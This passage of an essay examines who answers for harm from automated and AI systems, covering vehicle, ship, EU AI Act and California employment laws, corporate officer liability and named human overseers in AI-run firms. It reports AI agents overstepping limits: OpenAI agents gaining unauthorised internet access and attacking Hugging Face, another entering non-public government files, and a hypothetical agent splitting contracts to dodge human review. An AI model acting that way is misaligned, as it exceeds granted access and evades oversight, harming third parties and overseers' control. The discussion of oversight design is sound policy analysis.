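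The German rule depends on the vehicle detecting its own limits. A supervisor who responds only to alerts can't help a pedestrian whom the vehicle has misclassified. German legislators accepted this risk and made the vehicle's keeper liable for the resulting harm, which seems more honest than asking a person to watch ten screens and blaming her when she misses something.

### The master who isn't on board

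The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code keeps the centuries-old rule that a ship's captain, whom the law calls the master, is responsible for the vessel. The master has "overall responsibility for the ship at all times – even if not on board", according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*.

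Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, lists the four degrees of autonomy that the code covers, from a crewed ship whose software helps with decisions to a ship whose software makes them all. The master has less control at each successive degree but the same responsibility. A master who commands a crewless ship from a remote operations centre knows only what the sensors report, and can act only while the communications link works. On a fully autonomous ship, the master may learn of a course long after the software chose it, which is much the same position the captain of Flight 447 was in.

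Some details of the IMO's *MASS Code* favour the master. When anyone is on board, the master should be there too (Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*), so no master has to protect passengers or crew from an office ashore. The code's chapter headings on software include "Controllability" and "Transparency and explainability". But the code is weak on training, because national authorities only "may" consider applying the usual standards for seafarers to staff in remote operations centres.

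The code leaves legal liability open, according to *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, which separates it from the master's operational responsibility and from the accountability of those who design and run the software. Courts will have to apply older law, under which masters have sometimes been treated harshly. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court sentenced the master of the tanker *Prestige* to two years in prison over a huge oil spill in 2002, although the Spanish authorities had refused to let the damaged ship shelter on the coast. A court may read the code's statement that the master is responsible "at all times" as assigning legal liability, which the code doesn't address.

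There is still time to fix this before the code becomes binding. The current version, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026)).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes what an overseer needs more fully than any of these laws. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. It splits the duties between two companies.

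Article 14 requires the provider, which builds the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system, stop it, and decide not to use it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

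Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Together these cover every part of effective control except time, which Cigna's medical directors lacked. A regulator could argue that "support" includes a workload that allows a real review, but the Act sets no limit on cases per hour and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Awareness of automation bias is also a doubtful safeguard, since the programmers in Section 7 had a similar warning and still missed most of the hidden defects.

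Providers and deployers that neglect these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act neither punishes nor protects the overseer. National law still governs whether a victim can sue her, a prosecutor can charge her or her employer can dismiss her. A deployer could use its records of her training as evidence that she should have known better. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for victims to sue over harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

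Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No regulator has yet been able to decide what effective oversight means under the Act.

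### California's law on firing by software

California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) called the bill the first of its kind in the United States. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, applies from 1 July 2027 and has two levels:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
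- An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision.

If the reviewer finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer can't use it for that decision. This gives the reviewer a real veto, which Uber's reviewers in Kraków may not have had. The employee gets a notice that the decision was based mainly on software, with contact details for someone who can explain more.

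The reviewer may check the output against personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. She may also check it against the data the software used, which is a much weaker check. If a warehouse scanner wrongly recorded that a worker was idle for two hours, a reviewer who consults the scanner's log will repeat the error. Independent information probably helped the Allegheny call screeners, but the law makes it optional and sets no minimum time or training for the review.

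It is also unclear whether the law protects a reviewer who disagrees with the software about a colleague. The law forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, report violations or help enforce it, and a manager's disagreement alone might not count as any of these.

The employer alone is liable, at $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours of a manager's time, worth $180, an employer considering only the penalty would skip the review unless it expected the state to catch it more than 36% of the time. The real deterrent is somewhat stronger, because one dismissal could involve several violations and the state can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal fees. But enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Early versions of the bill let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that right, according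 to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. Employers will therefore want to describe their software as one factor among many, much as European companies add a human reviewer so that a decision isn't "solely" automated under the GDPR. California partly anticipated this. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the system or followed the rules.

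The law is narrower than a bill with the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The new law probably doesn't protect a contract driver whose account an algorithm closes.

### Guilty by position

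All of these laws are recent, and most regulate the machine as well as the human. An older American doctrine bases liability on who was in charge, regardless of the company's machinery. It comes from food and drug law, which has the longest record of punishing executives for failures they didn't personally commit.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to him about both. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in March 1972, conditions were better but rodents were still contaminating the food. The government charged the company and Park with violating the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates, including the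 vice-president for the Baltimore division, who was dealing with the problem. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to prove that he knew about the contamination or intended it. The court acknowledged that this standard was "demanding, and perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

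Justice Potter Stewart dissented because he thought the jury should have had to find that Park was at least negligent. He argued that the judge's instructions came close to telling jurors to convict Park if he was responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant. His objection matters for any law that names an officer, because if responsibility follows from the job title alone, careful and careless officers face the same penalty, and the threat of it gives neither much reason to improve.

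The powerlessness defence limits the doctrine, at least in principle, to people with effective control. Park could have closed the warehouse, and he had known since 1970 that the system of delegation wasn't keeping rodents out, so it is hard to see him as a victim.

### The vice-president responsible for going to jail

Drug companies in the United States are subject to the same Act as Acme was. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed 131 pharmaceutical executives in several countries for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984). Some told him their company had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". The company had drawn its lines of accountability so that this person would take the punishment if a serious violation came to light. Braithwaite supposed that such people had to be willing to be scapegoats to become vice-presidents, and that those who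 did well would later move to a safer post.

The arrangement turns an accountability rule into a liability sink in a few steps:

1. The law attaches the penalty to whoever has responsibility for an activity, so that someone with power will take care.
2. The company decides, on its organization chart, who that is.
3. It gives the title to someone who will accept the risk, and pays for it with a promotion and a higher salary.
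4. The budget and the production targets stay with other executives, who can now point to the chart.
5. When something goes wrong, prosecutors find a senior person with a matching job description, and may look no further.

Nobody has broken the rule at any step. The vice-president may even be a fair target under the Park test, since the title carries authority on paper. To use the powerlessness defence, the vice-president would have to testify that the job was a sham, against an employer that may be paying the legal bills. The threat of prison remains, but it falls on the one person the company chose because threatening them would change nothing. For the company, a violation costs only one salary premium, as it did for the firm in Section 2 that paid an officer instead of making the fix.

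Under the law as the Supreme Court stated it, designating a scapegoat does not by itself protect a company president. Several people can have authority to prevent the same violation, and Park lost even though he had named a vice-president who was handling the problem. A scapegoat protects the president only if prosecutors are satisfied with convicting the scapegoat. They might be, because convicting a willing defendant takes much less work than trying a president with good lawyers. Britain's Senior Managers regime reduces this risk because a regulator can question a firm's map of responsibilities before anything goes wrong.

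Braithwaite's evidence is a remark that executives made in confidential interviews more than 40 years ago. It may have been partly a joke, and he didn't trace any case in which one of these vice-presidents went to prison. The remark is still valuable because the executives had no obvious reason to invent something so unflattering, and because a company wouldn't write such an arrangement down.

### Laws with results and laws on paper

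| Law | Who answers for harm | What the human gets | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised company; the user after an expired transition demand | Immunity, a warning and time to respond | None; full implementation expected in late 2027 |
| US drone proposal (Part 108) | Operating company, with a named supervisor | Training from the company; no pilot's certificate | None; not final shortly before its December 2026 deadline |
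| German Road Traffic Act | Vehicle's keeper without fault; supervisor if negligent | Data, time to spare, technical qualification, power to deactivate, insurance | In force since 2021; no well-known liability ruling |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Master for operations; liability left to other law | Command; seafarers' training standards optional ashore | Voluntary since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Information, training, authority, support; no set time | None; apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
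| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Employer | A veto and access to evidence; no set time or training | None; applies from July 2027 |
| US Park doctrine | Any officer with authority to prevent or correct the violation | A defence of powerlessness | Convictions, including jail sentences |

Only the last row contains a record of punishment. In 2007 three executives of the drug maker Purdue Frederick, including its president, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin and paid $34.5 million between them. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, who helped run it, pleaded guilty and were each sentenced to three months in jail. An appeal court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), although its judges disagreed about whether the doctrine requires negligence.

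The defendants in these best-known cases ran their companies, unlike Braithwaite's vice-president. That is some reassurance about prosecutors, but famous cases are a biased sample. A vice-president who quietly pleaded guilty to protect a president wouldn't be famous, and the court record would probably describe a responsible officer who had failed to do the job.

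## Named human officers in organizations run by AI

The companies in the Park, Purdue and DeCoster cases employed many people besides the executives prosecutors charged. In an AI-run organization, meaning a firm or agency where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, the officer named under the law may be one of the few people there.

Organizations run by AI are still rare. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a global survey in which 10% of organizations said they had given decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected 35% to have done so within three years. Those figures probably include companies that let software decide a single routine matter. The debate about human officers therefore has to rely on arithmetic, experience with older kinds of firm, and a few incidents at AI companies that people still run.

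### What the proposals reserve for people

Delaware, where many large American companies register, already requires every director to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one human director per company. These rules give courts a person to summon, but they don't ensure that the director controls anything. Agencies already hire out nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that other people run, and an AI-run firm could hire one too.

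Newer proposals reserve particular decisions for people. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) reports a conference talk in which Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey described "human in command". Under this arrangement, AI agents prepare work such as a contract negotiation, but a person must sign off on any binding action. Shah contrasted this with arrangements where people only supervise agents that do repeatable tasks.

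Other proposals reserve ownership for humans. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends a named owner accountable for each agent's behaviour as well as its benefits. In IT Pro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says of AI workflows, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow.

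Reserving binding actions for humans is supposed to stop bad decisions before they take effect, while naming a human owner is supposed to ensure that someone notices problems and answers for them. Many advocates of these arrangements work for consultancies or software vendors that could profit from them, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

A rule that reserves decisions for humans based on size is easy to avoid. If contracts above $100,000 need a human officer's signature, a firm can split a larger deal into ten contracts for $99,000 each. An AI agent told to avoid delays might do this because smaller contracts go through faster, even if nobody intends to avoid the rule.

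### 1.4 seconds per decision

Suppose a firm has 2,000 agents, each of which raises 10 reserved decisions a day. One officer working eight hours without a break would have about 1.4 seconds for each of the 20,000 decisions, close to the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per claim.

If each decision needs five minutes of review, the firm needs 1,667 hours of review a day, or about 209 officers. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost roughly $31 million, or $6.25 a decision. With the error and catch rates from the example in Section 7, an officer stops 3 errors in 1,000 decisions, at a cost of about $2,100 per error. Review is clearly worthwhile for large payments but wasteful for small refunds, even before counting the sound decisions that officers hold up by mistake.

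A firm with one careful officer can approve only 96 decisions a day. If the agents keep working at their usual rate, the backlog after five days is about 99,500 decisions, which would take her more than four working years to clear.

The rule must therefore slow the firm down, force it to appoint more officers, or become a formality. A firm that competes on speed and cost will prefer the formality, especially if nobody checks how long the officer spends on each decision.

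The firm could also reserve only 96 decisions a day, which one officer could review properly, but something would have to pick those 96 out of the 20,000. If the agents pick them, the officer sees only what the agents classify as serious. Baum and colleagues suggest that the person in charge should instead set the conditions for referral in advance, along with the agent's other rules, and revise them after inspecting what happened. They list four ways this can fail: the person may write the wrong rules, the system may translate them incorrectly, the agent may not follow them, or the later inspection may miss the problem. An officer could reasonably answer for the first and last, but the other two depend mostly on whoever built or configured the system.

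### An officer who takes samples

An officer who can review 96 decisions a day could also use those reviews to monitor the whole system. Suppose she checks a random sample of 96 decisions after they take effect, still catches 60% of the errors in it, and halts the agents if she finds two or more errors in a day. Normally, 0.5% of decisions are wrong, but one day a software change raises that to 5%.

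| | Normal day | Day of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among 20,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors she can expect to find | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Chance that she halts the agents | 3% | 79% |

She would halt the agents unnecessarily about once every 29 working days and would probably catch the fault on the day it appeared. If she instead approved the same 96 decisions in advance, she could stop less than 0.5% of the errors.

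Sampling doesn't undo the 1,000 wrong decisions already made that day, so it suits refunds and delivery schedules better than surgery or the release of dangerous software. An officer in an AI-run firm would need both methods, approving in advance only the few actions that nobody can reverse. The arithmetic also holds only if her sample is random and she can see the underlying facts, and neither is certain if the agents assemble the files.

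### How the job differs from a pilot's or a trader's

A pilot has instruments built by other companies, and a trader can look up a market price, but the officer of an AI-run firm may get all her information from the system she is supposed to check. If an agent misinterprets a supplier's offer, its summary will contain the same mistake. If summaries hide the fault in four out of five bad decisions, an officer who catches 60% of the errors she can see will catch only 12% of all errors, however much time she has.

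Courts have been unsympathetic to officers who relied on what others prepared. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal arrangements for AI agents, cites the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had relied on finance staff and auditors when they approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The judge held that they should have read and understood the accounts themselves, and that a board can control how much information it receives. This was fair to the directors, who knew what the company owed and could have asked questions, but it would be much less fair to an officer whose only source of information was the AI.

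The AI may know more than the named officer does. Schmitz and Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) that this needn't prevent oversight, because a person can check whether a system works without knowing how it works. For example, if an AI system highlights where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right. They think such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy if people can read the system's inputs and outputs.

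An officer may be able to read an AI system's output but not check it in the time available. If the system compares two documents, she can quickly confirm the disagreements it highlighted, but she has to read both in full to find one it missed. She may have nothing to check a forecast or a negotiating strategy against until months later.

The agents also act in many places at once. A pilot's mistake affects one aircraft, and even Citigroup's trader made only one bad order, which he could cancel. If 2,000 agents run on the same model, a single flaw can affect all of them at the same time. Schmitz and Bryson value the variety of moral outlooks among civil servants, who interpret vague instructions differently and sometimes question them or blow the whistle. Replacing a large staff with identical software removes many people who might have objected, leaving the officer to object alone.

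A firm run by AI can choose an officer for her willingness to take the legal risk. Conventional companies did this too, if the executives Braithwaite interviewed were telling the truth about the vice-president responsible for going to jail. But that vice-president probably also had a department to run, and other employees knew what went on in it. A firm that needs a human only for a signature can hire someone with no other duties, no colleagues and few assets to lose.

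### Who answered for OpenAI's agents

Two incidents in 2026 raised the question of who is accountable when AI agents do something nobody ordered. The agents were working without a person approving each step, though neither incident happened at an AI-run organization, since OpenAI has thousands of employees.

In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reported that Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, described the first incident at a panel in Washington in October. During a training run between May and July, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face fought them off, and OpenAI later identified its own agents as responsible. The incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had isolated and monitored the agents properly and whether it had acted quickly enough.

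Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." California took that approach with OpenAI, *Law at the Speed of AI* reports. The state alleged that the company had endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. A court may reject these allegations.

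The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal. It reached internal files but no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August. On 10 September, it told the agency responsible, Services Australia, in a short email that recommended investigating the vulnerability. Elsewhere, the TechRadar article gives July as the month of discovery, which would make the delay longer.

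The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised, admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, and disclosed that its models had also interacted improperly with other government services in New South Wales and Victoria. Emails and text messages made public in November showed delays and worries within the Australian government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

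The main consequence in Australia is a law that the government plans to introduce in 2027. According to Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. AI companies will have to immediately report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and a new regulator will be able to evaluate models independently and impose penalties. The government will also consider changing the criminal law for serious misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Until the law passes, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents.

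OpenAI answered as a company, first to the agency, then to the public, politicians and the State of California. Nobody appears to have publicly penalised an individual employee over either incident, and neither produced a well-known moral crumple zone. One reason may be that no overseer had approved the agents' actions, so reporters and officials had nobody to single out. If OpenAI had employed an officer to sign off on every action, attention might have centred on her, even though she couldn't have reviewed a meaningful share of them.

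The Australian case suggests that a named officer could usefully have a legal duty to notify victims within, say, three days of discovering an intrusion. It would have been hard for any individual to prevent the agent's intrusion as it happened, but people decided to wait weeks after discovering it before notifying the victim. An officer with this duty would have had the information, time and authority to comply. Punishing her for missing the deadline would be fair, and the threat would probably work.

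### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These include controls to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
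2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these teams and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify one method of testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page and quotes the president's term for the approach, corporate "self-policing". The accord's text does say, though, that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

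The accord makes a committee responsible, which is probably better than naming a junior employee. Directors can question the chief executive and hear from outside auditors, so they have more independent information than Knight Capital's chief executive had when he signed his certificate. But the four commitments don't mention stopping a training run, delaying a release or telling victims, and the accord sets no penalty for a committee that reads the reports and does nothing. A firm with very few human employees might also struggle to fill an internal team and an independent committee with different people.

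### Discretion and something to lose

Schmitz and Bryson offer the most developed argument for keeping people in these positions. They write about government agencies, whose authority in a democracy depends on a chain of responsible people that ends with elected politicians. Each person in the chain must have something to lose and some discretion, because no set of instructions covers every case.

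The second requirement rules out AI systems. Punishment affects people because they value their time, freedom, income and rank, and can't simply switch off those concerns. An operator can make an AI system respond to penalties, but can just as easily stop it from responding or delete its memory of them. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that hides a responsibility gap by treating an AI system as a moral agent. In their view, ethics sinks result from design decisions, and an institution that allows one is negligent.

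Under the framework, an agency should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure the people who use AI can verify that it works, and introduce AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

Civil servants traditionally accepted narrow instructions from their superiors and gave up some freedom to act on their own convictions, and in exchange carried little or no blame for decisions that followed the rules. An officer who only signs off on decisions at an AI-run firm also has little freedom, but she carries the blame even when the firm followed its own rules. Having something to lose is necessary for accountability but can't be sufficient, because a high enough salary may persuade her to accept the risk.

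Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems from psychology. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, they argue that progressive discipline and accountability chains assume a continuous person who accumulates experience and answers for past choices. An agent's good track record is still evidence of how reliably it performs a familiar task, but they think it isn't evidence of character. An officer who has watched an agent handle 10,000 invoices correctly shouldn't infer that it will negotiate a contract honestly, as she might with a trusted employee.

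### Strict liability on the firm

Another approach is to hold the firm strictly liable for whatever its agents do. *Acting with AI* (2026) traces this view to scholars such as David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable way to allocate harm from advanced AI. The paper favors fault-based liability when a court can reconstruct how the human and the AI planned and acted together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence doesn't exist. With 2,000 agents making 20,000 reserved decisions a day, such evidence often won't exist in a form a court can use.

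*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that EU countries had until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. A producer is liable without fault for a defect, including one that arises because the system kept learning after the sale. If the producer refuses a court order to hand over technical evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This addresses part of Matthias's worry about machines that change after they leave the factory, but the directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

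The deployer may be liable for its agents much as an employer is for its employees. An employer's liability depends on its control over how the work is done, and the paper suggests that a firm that can configure, constrain and shut down an agent probably has enough control. This could give firms a reason to keep less control over their agents. Liability without fault would remove that reason, because a firm would pay regardless of how much control it kept.

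Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain in the law, especially for model developers. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for deployers as an open question and warns that, without insurance or other ways to manage the risk, it would discourage firms from using agents at all. Strict liability is partly meant to discourage use, since a firm shouldn't use agents whose harm exceeds their benefit, but insurers need accident data before they can set sensible prices.

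The Washington panel discussed a model from the nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, and it caps their total liability. Victims get paid, but because of the cap, the industry doesn't bear the full cost of the very worst accidents, and accidents on that scale are what worry people most about AI.

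*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special companies, called A-corps, through which people would deploy AI agents. The paper argues that making a person liable for AI agents may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective" because people can't perfectly monitor or control them. The owners of an A-corp would have limited liability, as shareholders do, though courts could make them pay in some cases, and the law could extend their liability if it proved too weak. Without that extension or compulsory insurance, an A-corp with $10,000 in the bank would shield its owners from liability as well as any human officer would.

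### A name for every agent

One practical argument for named owners doesn't depend on punishment. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes widespread unapproved use of AI agents inside organizations, often without directors' knowledge. A firm that runs no agent without an owner at least has a list of its agents and someone to contact when one causes a problem.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a similar legal proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Medieval English law distinguished ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, foxes and wolves, and the researchers suggest sorting AI systems in a similar way, by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization can answer for them. New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, would count as an ordinary dog, and its owner would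 have to fix the mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. The owner in the article's examples is a city, a hospital or a manufacturer, all of which can pay. If an employee were the owner instead, the victim would be seeking compensation from someone with much less money.

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 21 of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, five disagreed or strongly disagreed, and three were neutral. Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" "a governance fiction". Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, warned that talking as if agents decide makes it easier for firms and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi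 Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents this way might be fine outside high-stakes decisions.

The vote is less informative than it looks because the statement can mean either that an AI agent makes decisions or that it can bear the blame for them. An agent that picks a supplier without asking anyone is making a decision in the ordinary sense, and a firm that ignores this will design poor controls. It doesn't follow that the agent can bear the blame. A panellist who accepts the first claim but rejects the second could reasonably vote either way. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) explains how the two become confused. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without step-by-step instructions, but companies can use the same word to explain a failure, even though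 people chose the system's permissions, training and use.

SmarterArticles reports that the article's recommendations include "Name a human accountable for every decision" and "Govern the system, not the agent," and points out that the two are in tension. A firm can name someone in a minute, but sharing responsibility among developers, deployers and managers takes contracts and effort, so a busy firm may follow only the first recommendation. That recommendation is also unworkable as written for an AI-run firm, because one person can't meaningfully answer for each of 20,000 decisions a day. That person could answer for a limited number of them and for the rules that govern the rest.

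Donna Wilczek, an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, has a better rule for choosing the named officer. "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake," she told IT Pro. Under this rule, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for its design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for what she had the power to decide. In *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, Wilczek (2026) adds that approval isn't the same as accountability, and that reviewers need reasons, time and the freedom to refuse.

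### Five conditions for a real officer

These arguments suggest five conditions that separate an officer with effective control from a liability sink. An auditor or regulator could test each one before anything goes wrong.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Power to halt | She stops the agents in an unannounced drill, and nobody can restart them without a recorded reason |
| Independent information | She gets the original records for a random sample without asking the AI or the managers it reports to |
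| Capped workload | Decisions beyond her daily limit wait, and she catches planted errors at the rate the firm claims |
| Record of refusals | The firm logs each refusal, what followed, and what happened to her pay and position |
| Undiminished company liability | The firm owes victims the same amount whether or not she signed |

The drill matters because the officer's power to stop the agents may fail when she needs it if it exists only in her job description. The technicians at Knight had good reason to disconnect SMARS but no procedure for doing so. The firm should also use the drill to find out, before an emergency, what can go wrong when the agents stop. Agents that halt halfway through a batch of payments could leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all.

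Independent information is probably the hardest condition to meet. A second AI system from another supplier could check the first, but if both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes. A small human staff who can call customers and suppliers would be slower but more independent, much like the call screeners in Allegheny County.

The number of refusals is hard to interpret without the other tests. An officer who reviews 96 decisions a day sees about 24,000 a year. If 0.5% are wrong and she catches 60% of those, she should refuse about 72 bad decisions, so a record with no refusals would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, then at the same catch rate she would have about a one-in-four chance of going a year without a correct refusal. Planted errors can show whether an officer with no refusals is rubber-stamping or has had few errors to catch.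 What happens to officers who refuse also matters, because if a firm replaces each one after her third refusal, the next will learn how many it tolerates. A regulator could require the firm to report the reason whenever an officer leaves.

The last condition removes the firm's reason to hire a scapegoat. If her signature doesn't reduce what the firm owes, the firm gains from employing her only if she prevents harm or the law requires someone in her role. Courts would have to refuse to enforce contracts that shift the firm's debts onto her, and the firm would need enough assets or insurance to pay. She would still be personally liable for things she controlled, such as hiding a fault, ignoring an alarm or failing to tell a victim about an intrusion.

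### Objections

The conditions are expensive to meet. A firm that used to pay one officer to sign things might need several, with a staff, an independent data feed and regular drills. A person running a small business with 50 agents couldn't afford any of that. The conditions should depend on how much harm the agents can do. A shop whose agents answer emails and reorder stock might need only insurance and an owner who can switch them off. For a firm that moves billions of dollars or writes software for hospitals, a few million dollars a year is a modest expense, and a firm that can't afford it probably can't cover the damage from its accidents.

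Others will object that making the firm liable leaves no clear culprit. This is a serious objection because, as Section 2 explains, a family that receives a payment still doesn't learn why someone died, and shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines. But blaming one person is useful only if she is the right one. The family could still question the officer, who would have the records to answer them. Prosecutors could still charge her or an executive for what each personally did, but no one could be convicted just because her name was on the form.

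An officer may refuse too often if everyone can blame her for a bad approval but hardly anyone can blame her for a bad refusal. If she holds up 50 sound loans to stop three bad ones, her caution hurts the applicants. The log should therefore track refusals as well as approvals, and the firm should reimburse her when a reasonable approval turns out badly. She will probably still be more cautious than the firm would like, which is part of the reason a law would require a human officer.

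A more basic objection is that the officer may make decisions worse if the AI is more accurate than she is, as the experiments in Section 7 suggest. The conditions allow for this, because an officer who catches few planted errors and rejects many good decisions has shown that her approval adds nothing. The firm could then drop the approval and keep its liability, her power to halt the agents, and her duty to report and explain. Legislators who want a human signature for other reasons, such as a citizen's right to have a person hear the case, should state those reasons and not count the signature as a safety measure.

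Firms may also move to countries that don't require human officers. A country can limit this by applying its rules to any firm that does business there, but the rules will be hard to enforce against a company whose only human is a nominee abroad. Compulsory insurance would be easier to enforce, since a local bank or customer can ask for proof of cover before dealing with the firm.
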